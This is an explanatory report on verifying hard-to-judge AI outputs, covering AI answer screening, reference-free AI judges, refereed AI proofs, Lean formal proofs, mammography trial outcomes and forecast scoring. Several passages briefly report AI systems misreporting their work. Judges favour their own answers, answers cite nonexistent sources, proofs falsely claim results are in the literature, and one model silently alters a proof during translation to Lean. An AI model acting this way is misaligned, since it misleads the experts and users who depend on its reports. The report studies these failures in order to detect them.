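| OpenAI's o3 with a simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 195 |
| o3 with three stages of checks | 71 | 22 | 49 |
| o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both using the three stages | 40 | 16 | 24 |

In the first stage, a model infers what question the answer would fit and compares that question with the real one. The second stage checks for errors of fact and logic, and the third checks whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage runs three times, and a single failure is enough to reject the answer.

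An expert who read only the 40 answers that passed the strictest screen would find 16 correct ones, compared with about five among 40 chosen at random. But the screen also rejected 49 of the 65 correct answers. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 87% that would result from rejecting every answer.

The same problem weakens one of the study's arguments for AI screening. The researchers observed that o3 answered about 20% of hard questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy, and took this as evidence that checking is easier than answering. The two figures aren't comparable, because when at least 80% of answers are wrong, a judge that rejects them all is at least 80% accurate.

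Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed screening, and people managed to check 91. They judged only 10 correct, or 11%, whereas 40% of the answers that passed the best screen in the test were correct. Many of the wrong answers cited sources that did not exist. The screening may have been less accurate on these questions, but correct answers were probably also rarer, which could explain the drop by itself. If only about 3% of all the answers were correct, the best screen's error rates in the test would produce a figure close to 11%.

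The researchers also compared the screen with human reviewers on 25 questions answered by four models. The screen and the reviewers agreed on every answer from three of the models, but only because both rejected them all. The screen passed three of the fourth model's answers, and the reviewers accepted one.

The UQ study recommends against using AI screening to rank models. Six AI validators judging the same answers put four different models first. The strongest validator ranked the models correctly, but on questions without known answers, nobody could have known which validator to trust.

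Nie and colleagues later used *one-sided verification*, which first limits the share of correct solutions a screen may reject. Evaluators might set that limit at 5%, then choose the method that removes the most wrong solutions. The table shows the share of wrong solutions removed under that limit by three methods, all using the same fairly weak model.

| Problems | Repeated votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained checker |
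|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Solutions marked step by step by mathematicians | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level mathematics | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one solution in ten is correct and screening rejects 5% of the correct ones, an expert would have to read 7.1 research-level solutions to find each correct one after screening by voting, 5.0 after OSVerify, and 4.6 after OSVerify with the trained checker. That is a useful reduction, but most of the solutions the expert reads are still wrong.

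These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the rejection threshold using the same correct solutions they used to measure the results. On an open problem, evaluators would have to take the threshold from other problems and assume that it carries over. Results can also be sensitive to the threshold. When the researchers set it so that no correct solutions were rejected, the untrained version could not reject any of the wrong competition solutions.

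They also paired OSVerify with an AI problem-solver, using stronger models and no formal proof checker. The pair produced proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several areas of mathematics. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts confirmed them. The result shows that such a screen can help with real research, but it doesn't provide an error rate, which would require counting the other proofs that passed but turned out to be wrong.

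### AI judges without a reference answer

Most screening depends on an AI judge that has no correct answer to compare with. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well such judges do on questions they cannot answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Human experts marked 1,200 AI responses as right or wrong. AI judges then picked the response they considered correct from pairs of one right and one wrong response.

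The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts, separately for questions the judge itself had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
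| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, the AI judges agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When a judge wrote its own reference and got the answer wrong, agreement changed little or fell. A reference written by an expert restored most of the agreement, and a small model given one could judge better than GPT-4o without a reference.

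The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Judges did nearly as well with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, which may save experts some work. When the researchers added mistakes to good references, judges did worse than with no reference at all. This is a practical risk, since 15 of the 40 AI-written references in the existing benchmark had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

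The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones can answer many more questions, so the limit affects fewer questions now, but it still applies to problems that nobody has solved. For those, people can't supply a correct reference or tell whether the judge would have found the answer.

On tasks that experts can do, how closely AI judges agree with them depends on the field and on the judge's instructions. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), an AI evaluator agreed with financial experts' preferences on 73.3% of answer pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. The comparison favours the AI a little, because a third expert had settled the experts' disagreements before the researchers scored the AI. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge and experts from 0.20 to 0.63. But someone without financial expertise had written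 the prompt that produced the 0.20, and human graders using the rubric reached 0.97. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an AI's marks on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the examining committee.

AI judges can also be biased towards their own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it, and that giving them an expert's reference answer reduced this bias. In the UQ study, OpenAI's models also overrated one another's answers, and the three-stage check removed most of that bias.

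Newer models still have this bias. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on its own everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If an organisation let such a model choose between the model's own report and an employee's, it could end up with the worse one. Using a different company's model as the judge would avoid the most direct form of this bias, but the two models may still share mistakes.

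## Replacing expert judgement with formal proof or later outcomes

An organisation doesn't have to rely on anyone's preference between two answers if a formal proof or a later outcome can show which is right. A computer can check every step of a formal proof in mathematics, and in medicine and forecasting people can wait to see what happens. Both methods still need expert judgement, but what experts have to judge is often easier than the original output.

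### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) test whether AI systems can prove research-level mathematics. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. They had a proof for each question, but an AI system might find a different one, so experts still had to read every attempt. The project had no formal grading scheme.

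OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems on 14 February. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI published six days later, reports that at least five had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had at first thought its proof of the second problem was probably correct too, but after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, it accepted that the proof was wrong. For some problems, people at OpenAI had picked the best of several attempts, which can favour a wrong proof that looks right. Google DeepMind's *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that most of the experts consulted thought its system had solved six of the problems, but they were not unanimous about the eighth problem.

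*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) made the process more like journal refereeing. Four AI systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 solutions rather than 40, because a technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem. In June, 30 referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors used their reports to give it one of four grades.

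| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or a correct proof with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The top two grades counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

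Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them to call revisions minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the error that nobody would need to review the correction. This is a good rule because whether a correction needs review is a more definite question than how serious an error is.

The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. All three passing solutions to one geometry problem closely followed a published proof by the mathematician who had set the problem, and two of them did not cite him. A journal would probably have rejected at least one of these for plagiarism, but the grade mainly reflected whether the mathematics was correct.

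The written summaries show referees agreeing on a grade for at least 21 of the 39 solutions and disagreeing on two. The summaries for the other solutions don't give every referee's grade. In one of the two disagreements, one referee considered the solution flawless and another wanted clearer wording. In the other, the referees agreed about what was wrong but debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The AI had falsely claimed that a crucial fact was already in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it.

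These referees met in person and could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, so referees working separately might have agreed less often. Many of the rejected solutions were also easy to reject, because some were explicitly incomplete and others were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer.

Other faults were harder to see. The AI systems often proved routine steps in great detail and skipped the most difficult ones, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result they needed. One solution, to a problem about a heat equation with random noise, treated a theorem that holds only "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that mistake.

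### The October batch

In October, about 30 experts graded five systems on ten more problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with missing citations no longer received the same grade as one with a small error.

Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results:

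| System | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (several companies' models working together) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 |
| MerLean (built on OpenAI's models) | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 3 |
| Humanize (built on a model with downloadable weights) | 0 |

The organisers introduced negative scores so that systems would leave a problem blank instead of guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege left five of the ten problems blank, and three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten and got a higher share right. With so few solutions, the difference could easily be luck, but there is no sign that Siege could distinguish its correct proofs from its incorrect ones.

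Even correct proofs often had inadequate citations. First Proof (2026) reports that reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions from all five systems, about 45 in total, or more than one expert-day per solution. That is manageable for ten problems, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts the same week, and refereeing them at that rate would take more than 950 expert-days.

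### What Lean checks

The program Lean can do part of an expert's work in checking mathematical proofs. People or AI systems write a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small component called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic.

The Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, shows why formal proof is useful. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that took up about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that after years of work the referees were only "99% certain" of it, because they could not check all the computations. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal proof, using older programs of the same kind as Lean, and finished it in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales,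 2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years. AI has greatly reduced the work required. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took Claude 11 days.

The expert in the earlier example accepted 20% of wrong outputs, and even careful AI screening lets many wrong proofs through. A kernel that works properly accepts no invalid proofs, and fluent writing has no effect on it.

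But the kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a short formal version that looks right but is false. It is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

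That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the theorem weaker is worse, since someone may then prove the weaker version and claim to have proved the original. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about AI translations. Lean can accept a translated statement and its proof even when the translation has changed the meaning.

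### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The results covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. According to Xena, it did so because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code, although about 45% of all the manuscripts did. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

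The withdrawals alone are weak evidence for Lean. If 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, three chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. The three may also count as one mistake, since a sign error explains them all. The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that the kernel will not accept a proof if a sign error breaks one of its steps.

When a formal statement matches a paper's main theorem and the kernel accepts the proof, mathematicians can treat the theorem as proved. But for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and the written paper may still prove the conjecture. But a reader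 who relied only on the label "with Lean code" would wrongly assume that the paper's main theorem had been formally checked.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask before accepting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Eight days later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns where a function called the zeta function can equal zero. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, matches their checks to Buzzard's questions.

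| Question | What can go wrong | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | A definition differs from the usual meaning | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | It contains errors, or nobody has a large enough computer to find out | Dozens of people compiled it |
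| Does the code prove that statement? | The theorem has the right name but a different meaning | Two separate tools found an exact match with Mathlib's statement |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof |

The second question can be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a much larger machine.

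For the third, people can use a tool such as Comparator, which *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes. One person writes a challenge, a file that states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. Someone else fills the gap, and the tool checks the result against the challenge.

The fourth worry is a practical one, since Lean had a soundness bug earlier in 2026. Using several checkers helps for the same reason that using independent evaluators does. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so they are less likely to share a bug. Two of them also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A related doubt is that Lean rests on type theory rather than the set theory most mathematicians learned. Hales responds by citing a 1997 paper showing that each can be translated into the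 other, given some extra axioms about very large sets.

Only the first question still needs an expert's judgement about mathematics, and that judgement can be tricky even for a short statement. Fukui describes a problem with an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians normally leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have some value there, and nobody had deliberately chosen one. If the value had been 0, it would have counted as a counterexample, making the formal version false whether or not the original hypothesis is true. Two mathematicians worked out that the value was about −0.98, and the current formal version excludes the number 1.

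All of this happened before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. Fukui sensibly advises more scrutiny when the author of a proof also wrote the formal statement.

Longer statements are much harder to check. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, for which the company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, many of them in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most important definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That makes sense for accidental mistakes, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but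 it wouldn't help against a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

### A checked theorem that nobody understands

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. According to Fukui, the three concluded that formally verifying computer programs could never play the role that proofs play in mathematics.

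The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar objection to Alpöge's proof. It argues that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The association wrote this on the day of the release, before the checks were complete. Referees usually cannot offer full certainty either, as Hales found.

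Fukui replies that De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about when the social work would happen. People now do it before the proof, when they agree on what the formal statement should say, and after it, when they try to understand why the theorem is true. The dozens of people who compiled Alpöge's code also took part in a social process, though one that depends much less on reputation.

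The complaint about understanding is harder to answer. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument. One of the first guides for human readers is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 intermediate claims. Until people understand the ideas, they can't easily use them on other problems. Hales says he cares about the reliability of mathematics, while the association cares more about clarity, accountability and understanding. They disagree mostly about standards, and both sides can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is proved.

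Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make a more specific objection. Lean can show that a theorem is true without showing that the written proof published with it is correct. In one of their examples, a user gives an AI model a faulty proof that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The written proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong and also negative at $x = 0$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model used the correct factorisation when asked to translate the argument into Lean, but didn't mention the change. Lean's kernel accepted the translated proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

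Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The written paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is proved by a different argument. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they don't say the proof is wrong.

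This is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs the main theorem can rely on Lean, but anyone who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound in another paper has to check it separately, because it has not been formally checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This means no method can translate every text perfectly. Mathematicians can still agree on the meaning of a particular statement, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

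Formalising a proof as written can show where it fails. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a paper on the old puzzle of whether nine different square numbers can form a 3 × 3 magic square. A reviewer thought the proof was probably wrong, as most attempts on the problem had been, but didn't look for the error and suggested trying Lean. With the help of AI coding agents, Fukui formalised the argument until one step could not be proved. The manuscript had assumed that an expression could never equal a square number because it wasn't the square of a polynomial. But $t^2 + 1$ isn't the square of a polynomial either, and it equals 1 when $t = 0$. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow if the missing claim were true, so anyone judging the proof can now start from that claim instead of reading sixty pages.

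### Cancers found between screenings

Formal proof works only for claims that people can state formally. Nobody can prove in Lean that a radiologist was right to clear a patient, but the patient's later health may show it.

A large trial in Sweden could catch some mistakes like the one in the first example, where two radiologists both missed a tumour. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 women randomly divided into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

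If radiologists call a woman back, further tests show whether she has cancer. If they clear her, she has no further tests, but a tumour they missed may cause symptoms before her next screening. Doctors call a cancer found this way an *interval cancer*. The researchers followed the women for two years to count these cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
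| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut their reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this could be chance, because the data are consistent with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support does not make screening much worse, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

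The two percentages in the table should be read with care, because each group's total includes only the cancers that someone found. Two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. If the other group also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found only about 62% of them, not 73.8%. But if many of the extra cancers were harmless, finding them did the women little good. Longer follow-up would help to show how many were harmless.

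Some interval cancers are not mistakes, because the tumour grew so quickly that it was not visible at the screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of these, so the comparison is still fair even though the count in each group is a poor measure of how many tumours its readers missed.

### Research ideas, before and after

Outcomes can also correct experts' opinions of AI-written research ideas. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. For a later study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 specialists, who carried them out. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether the idea had come from a person or an AI model.

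The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. A proposal might look better than it is because a reviewer can tell from a description that an idea is unusual, but may not notice that it needs data nobody has, or that a simple existing method works just as well.

The second set of scores still came from experts, who had different evidence this time, so it isn't ground truth in the way that a later cancer diagnosis is. Each idea also got only one attempt, and a good idea can fail because of a programming error or a badly chosen experiment. Random assignment makes this less of a problem when comparing the two groups, but the result for any single idea is not very informative. Checking ideas this way also takes a lot of work. The 43 projects took more than 4,300 hours of specialists' time.

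### Scoring a forecast

A forecast with a clear question is much cheaper to score. Before the event, evaluators can only check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another. Afterwards, they can use the Brier score. For a single forecast, it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a new drug an 80% chance of approval. If regulators approve it, the model scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. If they reject it, the model scores 0.64, which is much worse.

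Like the logarithmic rule in peer prediction, the Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part is zero when $p$ equals $q$, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting anything else. The second part depends only on how uncertain the event is. Even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. Evaluators should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, because someone who answers only easy ones can get a better score than a more skilled forecaster who answers hard ones.

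One forecast is not enough to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose the drug really has an 80% chance of approval, and a second model says 60%. The second model is worse, but it will get the better score if regulators reject the drug, which has a 20% chance of happening. Over many questions like this one, the first model would average 0.16 and the second 0.20. A typical gap between them would take about 60 questions to reach the usual level of statistical significance. Those questions would also have to be independent, because 60 forecasts that all depend on the same election provide far less evidence than 60 unrelated ones.

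### What outcomes leave open

The Swedish women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A hospital choosing software today has good evidence about a system that is more than four years old. AI companies release new models every few months, so the evaluated system is often no longer available by the time the results come out. Evaluators can use an earlier sign, such as the number of cancers found at screening, but then they have to assume that it predicts the outcome they care about. They cannot wait for the outcome if the system might cause a catastrophe.

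People also see outcomes mostly for the options they choose. Imagine a research funder whose reviewers approve 100 of 1,000 AI-written proposals, and 60 of those projects succeed. The reviewers did no better than a lottery if 60% of the rejected proposals would also have succeeded, but very well if only 5% would have. The funder can't tell which is true from the 100 projects it paid for. Bail decisions have the same problem. If a judge or an AI model keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

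The funder could find out by also funding 30 of the rejected proposals, chosen at random. This costs money, but it is the only way to get direct evidence about the proposals reviewers reject. Doctors can't do the same with treatments they believe are dangerous, and courts would have trouble defending a similar experiment, so some mistakes in those fields will stay hidden.

Even when people see the outcome, something other than the AI's output may have caused it. A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot may recover anyway, and one who follows good advice may get worse. A forecast can also prevent the event it describes, as when a hospital opens another ward because it was forecast to run out of beds. The forecast will then get a bad Brier score even though it was useful. Randomly assigning patients to receive the advice or not would deal with many of these problems, but detecting a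 small effect takes a lot of patients.

No outcome can settle what people ought to value. The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot replies could run a trial in which half the users see a notice that the chatbot is not a professional. Suppose the notice leads more people to see a doctor but also more to close the chat and get no help. The psychiatrists could agree on the size of both effects and still disagree about whether the notice should be there.
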